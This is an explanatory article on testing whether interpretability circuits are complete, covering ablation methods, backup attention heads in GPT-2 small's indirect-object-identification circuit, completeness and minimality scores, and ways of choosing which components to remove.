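# Testing circuit completeness against hidden backup components

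## Circuits, ablation and backup components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of the work is finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually test such a claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the network still shows the behaviour.

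A circuit can pass that check and still leave something out. Some components have little effect while the rest of the network is intact but take over when part of it fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such components while analysing GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have since devised several tests of completeness, the property that a circuit and the full model still match after both lose the same components. All of these tests involve switching off parts of a model, so the parts and the ways of switching them off are explained first.

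### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network most language models use. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

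In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this architecture in a way that suits the search for circuits. They call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own.

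The heads within a layer run independently and in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another, and this operation has two separable parts. The first compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones, giving each position a weight. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The second determines which part of the attended token's vector the head takes and what it writes at the receiving position.

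Since outputs add up, several heads can write the same answer into the stream. Later heads also read a stream that includes earlier heads' outputs. Removing an early head therefore changes the input of every later head that reads from the same place, and may change what those heads write.

### Running a circuit by ablating the rest

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph M, whose nodes are the terms of the computation (attention heads, MLPs, token vectors) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit C is a subgraph of M, and the rest of the model is its complement, M∖C. Researchers can't run the circuit alone because its heads need to read from the usual kind of residual stream. Instead, they run the whole model and overwrite the output of each node in the complement with a value meant to carry no information about the task, which is called ablation, or knockout.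 The resulting logits define the circuit's function, C(x), and the circuit is faithful if C(x) performs about as well as the full model.

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. In an invented example, a head outputs a single number, which is 2, 4, 8 and 10 on four reference prompts. A later component passes on the amount by which this number exceeds 5, or nothing if it doesn't. On the prompt under study, the head outputs 10, so the later component passes on 5.

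| Ablation | Value in place of the head's 10 | What the later component passes on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2, 4, 8 or 10, at random | 0, 0, 3 or 5 (2 on average) |

On the same prompt, the head's measured importance is 5 under zero ablation, 4 under mean ablation and 3 under resampling ablation.

Zero ablation is the simplest method but the hardest to justify. The invented head never outputs 0 on the reference prompts, so zeroing it gives the later component an input it would never otherwise receive. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results. They suggest that later nodes may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed offset, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation both delete the information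 that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. An analyst can therefore remove the answer to one task while leaving, for example, general grammar processing intact.

Mean and resampling ablation can give different results. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that mean ablation inserts the average output, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. The two would agree if everything downstream were linear, but in the example the threshold at 5 makes them differ. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice, since the network actually produces every inserted value. A single draw is noisy, however, and they took replacement values from 15 alternative prompts.

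*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six ablation methods, including one that inserts the constant that least harms the model's performance. Researchers still use different methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

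### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues chose the task of indirect object identification (IOI). The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs more than once, and output the other.

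The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences and gave it an average probability of 49%.

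Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures for this kind of work. If a component makes any name more likely, it raises both logits, and the increases cancel in the difference. The logit difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so an analyst can divide it among the heads that wrote to the stream.

For mean ablation, the group needed reference sentences that contained no answer. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the helpful information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They computed each average within a single template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

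To trace the circuit they introduced path patching, which measures how much one head affects a chosen destination directly, without help from other heads. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its counterpart with three random names, and store the outputs of all the heads.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the head under study its output from the random-name sentence and hold every other head at its stored value, while the MLPs recompute.
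3. Record what now arrives at the destination, for example the final residual stream.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with that recorded value at the destination, and measure the new logit difference.

When Wang and colleagues applied the method to every head, with the final residual stream as the destination, five heads stood out. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. The first three are the name movers. They placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and they copy names in general. When the researchers fed name tokens through each head's output matrices, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whatever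 name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from high loss when it is wrong.

The group then worked backwards from the name movers, looking for the heads that feed them, then the heads that feed those, and so on. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
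| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives another signal that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
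| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the name movers' role after an ablation |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject". S-inhibition heads send the name movers both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and position mattered more in the group's experiments. The table omits MLPs because the analysis covered only attention heads.

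### How the backup heads came to light

Nearly every class in the circuit contained several heads doing similar work, and Wang and colleagues wanted to be sure they had not missed any. The name movers were the heads that wrote the answer, but ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had previously made only slight positive contributions now made the largest ones. The negative name movers counted less strongly against the answer, and head 10.7 now contributed towards it. The first round of path patching could not have shown these changes because it held all the other heads at their normal values, so it measured only what each head writes while the name movers are working.

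From the heads that now supported the answer, the group kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They call the choice arbitrary, and add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. What these eight heads had been doing before the ablation varied:

- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resembled name movers in what they attended to and what they wrote.
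- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both.
- Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and wrote in favour of "John", the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attended to the second "John". The paper's main text has it copying that name, while the appendix has it writing negatively.

The term "backup name mover" describes what the heads do after ablation, but it poorly describes what half of them do beforehand.

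Later measurements confirm the basic finding. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three name movers, and the logit difference fell by about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, but they do not account for the whole recovery. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to the two negative heads, which suppressed the answer less after the removal. Such partial recovery is called self-repair, whichever components produce it.

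Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout may have played some part in GPT-2 small, but it cannot be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

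### Dormant backups and active redundancy

A model can have two kinds of spare components. In active redundancy, two or more components carry the same information in the intact model. A dormant backup has little effect in the intact model but a large effect once the primary set, the components that normally perform the task, is removed.

Suppose heads A and B can each write 2 units in favour of the right answer, and a later component caps the total at 2. Under active redundancy, both heads always write 2. If B is a dormant backup, it writes only the difference between 2 and A's output. Ablation sets a head's output to 0.

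| Heads ablated | Active redundancy | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | A writes 2, B writes 2, result 2 | A writes 2, B writes 0, result 2 |
| A | B writes 2, result 2 | B writes 2, result 2 |
| B | A writes 2, result 2 | A writes 2, result 2 |
| A and B | Result 0 | Result 0 |

The ablation results are the same in both columns. Ablating one head at a time suggests that neither A nor B matters, and the behaviour declines only when both are ablated. In the intact model, an analyst inspecting B's output will see it writing the answer under active redundancy, but a dormant B looks idle. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score computed from that component's behaviour in the intact model.

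In real heads, dormancy is usually a matter of degree. The eight IOI backups together contributed 0.57 even before the name movers were ablated. It is also disputed whether such heads switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test oppose the signal all along and simply oppose it less when it weakens.

Backup components of either kind lower the measured importance of the component they cover for. If A contributes 10 units and B makes up 7 of them after A is removed, ablating A shows a loss of only 3. Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues estimate it at roughly 70% in the middle layers of their model, which leaves enough of the original effect to detect.

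The problem is worse for a whole circuit, because the faithfulness check ablates the complement, which contains the backup components. Suppose the proposed circuit is A alone. The check ablates B, A writes its 2 units, and the result equals that of the full model. Under active redundancy, ablating B removes only a surplus that the cap was already discarding, and if B was dormant, ablating it removes nothing. Wang and colleagues make the same point with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR, where finding either one is enough for a faithful circuit, although the model uses both. Even a circuit made up of B alone would pass the check. When A is ablated, a dormant B activates and supplies the full 2 units, so the analyst would identify a head that does nothing in the intact model as the mechanism.

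Wang and colleagues also built a smaller version of the IOI circuit, with the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and some of the heads that feed them, but none of the backup heads and neither of the negative heads. It matched the full model's average performance about as well as the 26-head circuit did.

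## The completeness criterion: the same removals from circuit and model

A faithful circuit can leave out backup components, so Wang and colleagues added completeness as a second criterion. The circuit and the model should still perform about equally well after the same components are removed from both.

### From faithfulness to completeness

Both criteria use the same measure of performance. Let f(C(X); X) be the logit difference of the circuit C on prompt X. F(C) is the average of this quantity over all the IOI prompts:

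F(C) = E[f(C(X); X)]

F(M) is the same average for the whole model, which is 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the faithfulness gap is |F(M) − F(C)|. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's performance. Their smaller circuit, which has no backups, has a gap of 0.1, so it looks slightly better on faithfulness alone even though it is less complete.

To test completeness, the researcher chooses a set K of components from the circuit and removes it from both sides. C∖K is the circuit without K, and M∖K is the model without K. The incompleteness score is

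|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

and a complete circuit has a small score for every K ⊆ C. The two terms come from different ablations. For F(M∖K), the researcher ablates only K, and everything else in the model can respond, including whatever the circuit left out. For F(C∖K), the researcher ablates K and the complement together. F does not have to be a logit difference. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) computes the same score from accuracy for an entity-tracking circuit in the language model Llama-7B, and names backup heads as a possible cause of high scores.

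Wang and colleagues motivate the definition with their OR model, which has two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each is serial, meaning that it fails if it loses any component. Suppose an analyst has found only C₁, which is faithful, and removes K = C₁ from both the circuit and the model. The circuit has nothing left and fails, but the model still has C₂ and succeeds, so the score is large. Removing a single component of C₁ would reveal the omission equally well, because it would also break the circuit.

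*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either one alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw seems to make a difference. This is overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR model. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as preempted causes, which an analyst can find only by first ablating the component that preempts them.

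In 2024, Mueller thought researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not true overdetermination, because the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up, so each has a measurable share. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller, say both are probably common. The incompleteness score detects either but does not distinguish between them.

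### A worked case with one backup

An invented model has two heads. Head A contributes 3 to the logit difference. Head B contributes 0 while A works and 2.5 once A is removed. With both heads removed, the logit difference is 0. The table gives the score for three proposed circuits.

| Circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | ∅ (nothing) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {A} | {A} | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
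| {B} | ∅ | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| {B} | {B} | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| {A, B} | ∅ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {A, B} | {A} | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| {A, B} | {B} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {A, B} | {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but when A is removed, the circuit loses all 3 units while the model loses only 0.5. The difference between these losses is the score, 2.5. Adding B to the circuit reduces the score to 0.

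B is the wrong head to identify as the mechanism, yet the circuit {B} has a faithfulness gap of only 0.5, because ablating A activates B. Removing B from both the circuit and the model reveals the mistake, because the circuit drops to 0 while the model, which wasn't using B, stays at 3.

In this example, {A, B} is also the entire model. An entire model is always complete because the two sides of the comparison are identical. An analyst could therefore satisfy the completeness criterion by leaving nothing out, so Wang and colleagues pair it with a minimality criterion that every component of the circuit must meet.

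### The score as the effect of the complement

The score has a simple interpretation, which follows from the definition:

1. C∖K is what remains of the model after the removal of both K and the complement, M∖C.
2. The run that gives F(C∖K) is therefore the run that gives F(M∖K) with one further step, ablating the complement.
3. The difference F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) is therefore the performance lost by ablating the complement when K is already gone.

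The incompleteness score is the absolute difference between the model's performance and the circuit's after the same set of components, K, is removed from both. If the model performs better than the circuit, the components outside the circuit were helping with the task after the removal, as a backup would. If the model performs worse, those components were hurting performance. Researchers who report only the absolute value discard this information.

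Two choices of K give tests that researchers also use separately. With K = ∅, the score is the faithfulness gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues also write as the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit. With K = C, the score is |F(M∖C) − F(∅)|, where F(∅) is the performance with everything ablated. This is the whole-circuit removal test, which measures how much of the task the rest of the model can do alone.

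Papers scale the second test differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides the difference by F(M) − F(∅), so a perfect circuit scores 0 and the circuit {A} above scores 2.5/3, or 0.83. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead compares the model without the circuit to the intact model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit, first with the circuit intact and then with it ablated too. They used 1,000 prompts and replaced each ablated head's output with its output on a matching prompt with random names. Ablating the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. The outside heads therefore helped the model while the circuit was working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone. This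 is why ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (3.68 against 4.75). The 1.44 isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' faithfulness gap of 0.46, which came from mean ablation.

A circuit can match the model when nothing is removed and when the whole circuit is removed, yet fail to match it when only part of the circuit is removed. Suppose that A and its backup, B, both need a signal from an earlier head, U, and that the proposed circuit is {U, A}. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both score 3. With the whole circuit removed, B receives no signal and stays inactive, so both score 0. Only K = {A} reveals the backup. B still receives the signal from U and becomes active, so the model scores 2.5 while the circuit scores 0. A backup name mover that relied on the S-inhibition heads to tell the names apart would behave like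 B.

This is why the definition requires a small score for every K, but checking every K takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each one needs two runs over the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest available proxy for whether a circuit and a model use the same algorithm, but also as computationally intractable. In practice, researchers test some of the subsets, so a low score applies only to the removals they tried.

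Gong and colleagues also report an "incompleteness", but they compute it slightly differently. They subtract the loss from removing a set K in the circuit, F(C) − F(C∖K), from the corresponding loss in the model, F(M) − F(M∖K). The result is how much the complement's effect changes when K is removed. For the circuit {A}, this measure and Wang and colleagues' score are both 2.5, because the circuit is perfectly faithful before the removal. Suppose instead that the circuit leaves out a head that always adds 1. Wang and colleagues' score is then 1 for every K, while Gong and colleagues' measure is 0, because it counts only changes in the omitted components' effect and ignores any effect that was already the same in the intact model.

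### A missing backup and a missing suppressor

The score is a net effect, so two omissions can offset each other. Suppose the model of A and B also has a third head, N, which contributes 0 while A works and −2.5 once A is removed. Every score for the circuit {A} is now 0. With K = {A}, B adds 2.5 to the model's performance and N subtracts 2.5, so the model's performance is 0, the same as the circuit's.

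If the analyst then discovers B and adds it, the incompleteness score rises from 0 to 2.5, even though the addition is correct. With K = {A} removed, the circuit {A, B} scores 2.5, while the model, which still contains N, scores 0. The incompleteness score returns to 0 only when the analyst adds N as well. An analyst who kept only additions that lowered the incompleteness score would reject B.

The backup and the suppressor cancel exactly at every K only if they switch on together. If N always contributed −2.5, the faithfulness test would already detect the omission, because the circuit {A} would score 3 and the model 0.5. The difference between circuit and model would then be 2.5 at K = ∅ and 0 at K = {A}, so comparing several removals can reveal an omission that one of them conceals.

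Suppressors are common enough for this to matter. The IOI circuit has two, the negative name movers, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that a faithful circuit may be missing components that inhibit performance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which still applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria, reports a final circuit of 189 heads that does better on its own than the intact model. The heads left out must therefore lower performance on balance, though some of them may help.

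### Averages that conceal opposite errors

Errors can also cancel across prompts, because F averages over the prompts before the score compares circuit and model. Suppose B copies the first name in the sentence once A is removed. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", B raises the logit difference by 2.5. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", B lowers the logit difference by 2.5. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each order, the model without A averages 0. The circuit {A} without A also averages 0, so the score is 0 even though circuit and model differ by 2.5 on every prompt. Averaging the absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt would instead give 2.5.

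The real IOI circuit shows a similar pattern. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* measured what percentage of the model's logit difference the circuit recovers on each prompt. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50% wide, and on some prompts recovery reached tens of thousands of percent. Recovery was consistently higher when the subject's name came first. These are faithfulness results, with K = ∅, but the averaging works the same way for any other K.

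*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a small example for another test of circuit claims, causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the claim implies that this should make no difference. The model in the example adds up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many, so its average error is 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis claims that the model ignores this last number, and the test therefore replaces it at random:

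- In half the cases the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which happens to correct the answer, and the error is 0.
- In another quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes. The post recommends looking at individual samples. It adds that such cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly, because a false hypothesis then has more room to improve on the model's performance.

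*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that agreement on a single sample is very weak evidence that two algorithms match. As an analyst adds connections to a circuit, the circuit's output on a given prompt can move away from the model's even while the circuit as a whole gets closer to the model. Results on individual prompts are therefore most useful when there are many of them. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of their 1,000 prompts, so their average doesn't come from a few extreme cases.

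### Backups behind backups

The analyst can find some backups only after finding others. For example, suppose the earlier model with A and B, but without N, also has a head D that contributes 2 only when both A and B are removed.

| Circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | {A} | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {A, B} | {A} | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| {A, B} | {A, B} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
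| {A, B, D} | {A, B} | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For the circuit {A}, the score of 2.5 comes entirely from B. D is also outside the circuit, but it becomes active only when B is removed from the model, and K can't include B because K can contain only components of the circuit. After the analyst adds B to the circuit, the removal that exposed B gives a score of 0, and the circuit seems to be repaired. Only removing K = {A, B} reveals D. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test after every addition, using sets K that include the new component.

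Ablating the whole complement at once prevents B and D from compensating for each other, so the incompleteness score records the full 2.5. If the analyst instead removed A and then tried the other heads one at a time, removing B would lower the model only from 2.5 to 2, because D would take over, and B would seem to contribute only 0.5. However, the incompleteness score shows only that something is missing, and the analyst still has to find out which component it is.

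These dependencies can be described formally as interactions, where the interaction between two heads is the change in one head's effect when the other is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the IOI backup head 10.2 reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after they had ablated the three name movers, an interaction of 0.26. Three other backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had almost the same effect in both conditions, so by this measure they are not dormant.

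Gong and colleagues prove that a component's effect after a set is removed equals its effect in the intact model plus its interactions with every non-empty subset of that set. D has no effect in the intact model and no interaction with A alone or B alone. Its effect of 2 after both are removed comes entirely from its interaction with the pair, so an analyst who measured every head and every pair of heads would not detect it.

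### Minimality and why a backup can meet it

Because the completeness criterion favors adding components, the minimality criterion requires a reason for including each one. Removing components from the circuit one at a time and keeping only those whose removal changes performance would exclude backups. In the circuit {A, B}, where B is a backup for A, removing B doesn't change performance while A is working.

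Wang and colleagues therefore allow the analyst to remove other components first. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K ⊆ C∖{v} that gives a high minimality score:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

This is the effect of removing v from the circuit when K is already gone. The formula is garbled in the text of the paper's first version, but the caption of the figure that plots the scores gives it in this form, as does *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). For B, the set K = {A} gives |F(∅) − F({B})| = 2.5, so B counts as necessary. In the OR model, C₁ and C₂ together are minimal for the same reason. Once K = C₂ is removed, removing any component of C₁ destroys the behaviour.

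Completeness fails if any single K gives a high score, whereas minimality needs only one K that does. The minimality test also ablates all components outside the circuit throughout, so it provides no information about them.

For the IOI backups, Wang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively. With the three name movers gone, the circuit's logit difference was 2.11. They then took out six of the backups one after another:

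| Backup removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The size of each step depends on the order of removal, because when the first heads were removed, others remained to compensate for their loss. For the remaining two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, K also had to contain the negative heads, and each backup still changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. That change is about 1% of the model's logit difference of 3.56 and is the lowest score in the circuit. Wang and colleagues accept it as non-trivial, but acknowledge that some heads make a small individual contribution. A threshold this low is easy to meet when the analyst can choose K freely.

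A high minimality score also doesn't mean that a component helps, because the score measures the size of the change in logit difference and ignores its direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which gives a score of 0.20. The same is true of the negative heads, where removing 10.7 after 11.10 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

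Other definitions of minimality would exclude backups. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) classifies circuits by which removals make them unfaithful. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component makes it unfaithful, but removing several at once may not. If one head adds 2 and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the result but removing both does not. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any component or combination of components makes it unfaithful. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit.

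The circuit {A, B} is not even locally minimal in this sense, because A alone is faithful. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return {A} and discard the backup, B, even though {A} has an incompleteness score of 2.5.

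## Choosing what to remove, and results on real circuits

Since the 26-head IOI circuit has about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested only a small sample of removals. They removed random sets of heads, one class of heads at a time, and sets found by searching for the worst case. The circuit looked complete under the random and class removals, but badly incomplete under the removals found by search.

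### Random sets, whole classes and greedy search

For the random removals, the group drew ten subsets of the 26 heads, with every subset equally likely. This is the same as tossing a fair coin for each head, so a typical draw removes about 13.

For the class removals, K was a whole class of heads, such as the three name movers. The circuit should do badly without a key class, but the model might still do well if redundant heads outside the circuit compensate. A class removal therefore tests directly for redundancy, provided the analyst has classified the heads correctly.

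The greedy search builds K one head at a time:

1. Start with an empty K.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. Add to K whichever of the ten raises the incompleteness score most.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 draws at random, so each run takes a different path. The group ran the search ten times and kept the highest-scoring sets, including sets from the middle of a run. Building a seven-head K means testing 70 sets with two performance measurements each, for a total of 140, whereas an exhaustive search would take about 134 million measurements.

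Step 3 follows the paper's main text, but the algorithm in the appendix instead adds the head v with the largest |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. This is the change in the circuit's own performance and doesn't involve the model. The two rules can lead to different sets, as in the earlier example of the circuit {U, A}, where A and its omitted backup, B, both need a signal from U.

| Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Change in the circuit | Incompleteness score |
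|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| {U} | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A search on the incompleteness score picks A and exposes the backup. The printed rule can't distinguish A from U, and if it picks U, no later removal will reveal B. The printed rule may be an error in the write-up. If the group used it, their reported scores are still valid, because they ranked the resulting sets by incompleteness score, but searching on that score from the start might have found larger gaps.

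### The IOI circuit with and without its backup heads

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on their smaller circuit, which has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. The greedy search drew five heads per round for this circuit and ten for the 26-head circuit, which is the same proportion of each.

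| Removed set K | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets | Small | Large, with the model far ahead of the circuit |
| Whole classes | Small | Large, with the model far ahead of the circuit |
| Greedy sets | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The smaller circuit matches the model more closely when nothing is removed, but removing heads at random or by class reverses that ranking. For example, removing the name movers leaves the smaller circuit with no heads that copy names, while the model still has its eight backups. The larger circuit includes those backups, so it stays closer to the model.

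The greedy search then found sets on which the larger circuit also failed. A score of 3.09 is 87% of the model's original logit difference. A gap that large would arise if either the model or the circuit still did the task almost normally while the other could no longer tell the two names apart. The paper lists four of the greedy sets.

| Heads in K | Classes they come from |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | Two name movers, two induction heads, one previous token head |
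| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | One name mover, both negative heads, one S-inhibition head, one induction head, one previous token head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | One negative head, one induction head, both previous token heads |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | One name mover, both negative heads, one backup, one duplicate token head, one induction head, one previous token head |

Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets and left them for future work. All four contain an induction head and a previous token head, which together signal that a name is a repeat, and none contains all three name movers. This may mean that the circuit lacks some of the components the model uses to detect the repeated name, and that the missing components are not further copies of the name movers. Four sets are too few to support more than a guess.

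It's also unclear how small the "small" scores were. The group's minimality results allow a rough check on one of them. Without the name movers, the 26-head circuit has a logit difference of 2.11. The full model loses only 5% without them, which would leave it at about 3.38. The gap would then be about 1.3, more than a third of the full model's original logit difference. But the two figures may not be comparable. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in the minimality results, while the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10, so the group may have used different prompts for the two measurements.

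### What a pass under weak sampling rules out

Ten random draws give little information about 67 million subsets. If a quarter of all subsets, nearly 17 million, had high scores, ten draws would still miss all of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Random draws also tend to remove many heads. The four greedy sets above have between four and seven heads, and fewer than 1.5% of all subsets have seven or fewer.

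Large removals are a poor way to find backups because they also tend to break the backups' inputs. Suppose a backup name mover relies on the S-inhibition heads and activates only when all three name movers are removed. It appears at full strength only if K contains all three name movers and none of the four S-inhibition heads. One random subset in 128 meets that condition, so ten draws have less than an 8% chance of including one. In most other draws, either a name mover remains and the backup contributes less, or the backup loses part of its input.

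Class removal avoids this problem because it takes out only the three name movers. But it can find only omissions that match the analyst's classes. Each of the four greedy sets contains components from at least three classes, so the group would never have tried any of them by removing classes.

Greedy search can also fail to detect an omitted backup. Suppose a circuit contains two heads, A₁ and A₂, either of which can produce the full 3 units alone, and omits a backup that supplies 2.5 when both are gone. Removing either head alone leaves both the circuit and the model at 3, so the score doesn't rise. A greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing A₁ or A₂, and it may use its rounds to remove other heads that raise the score slightly. If the analyst has put A₁ and A₂ in one class, removing that class immediately gives a score of 2.5.

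The highest score a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the circuit's worst score. A single high score is enough to show that the circuit and model behave differently, but the strength of the evidence from a run of low scores depends on how thoroughly the analyst searched. Comparisons between circuits also depend on the search. Random and class removals showed that adding the backup and negative heads had improved the IOI circuit, though not that the improved circuit was complete. This improvement would not have been visible from the greedy scores alone.

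### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Later researchers have mostly kept to the easier ways of choosing what to remove. In 2024, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* used random sets and whole groups of heads, with no greedy search. The task was to read a list of what seven boxes contain, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and complete "Box F contains the". The researchers measured accuracy, which would be 0.14 for guessing among the seven objects.

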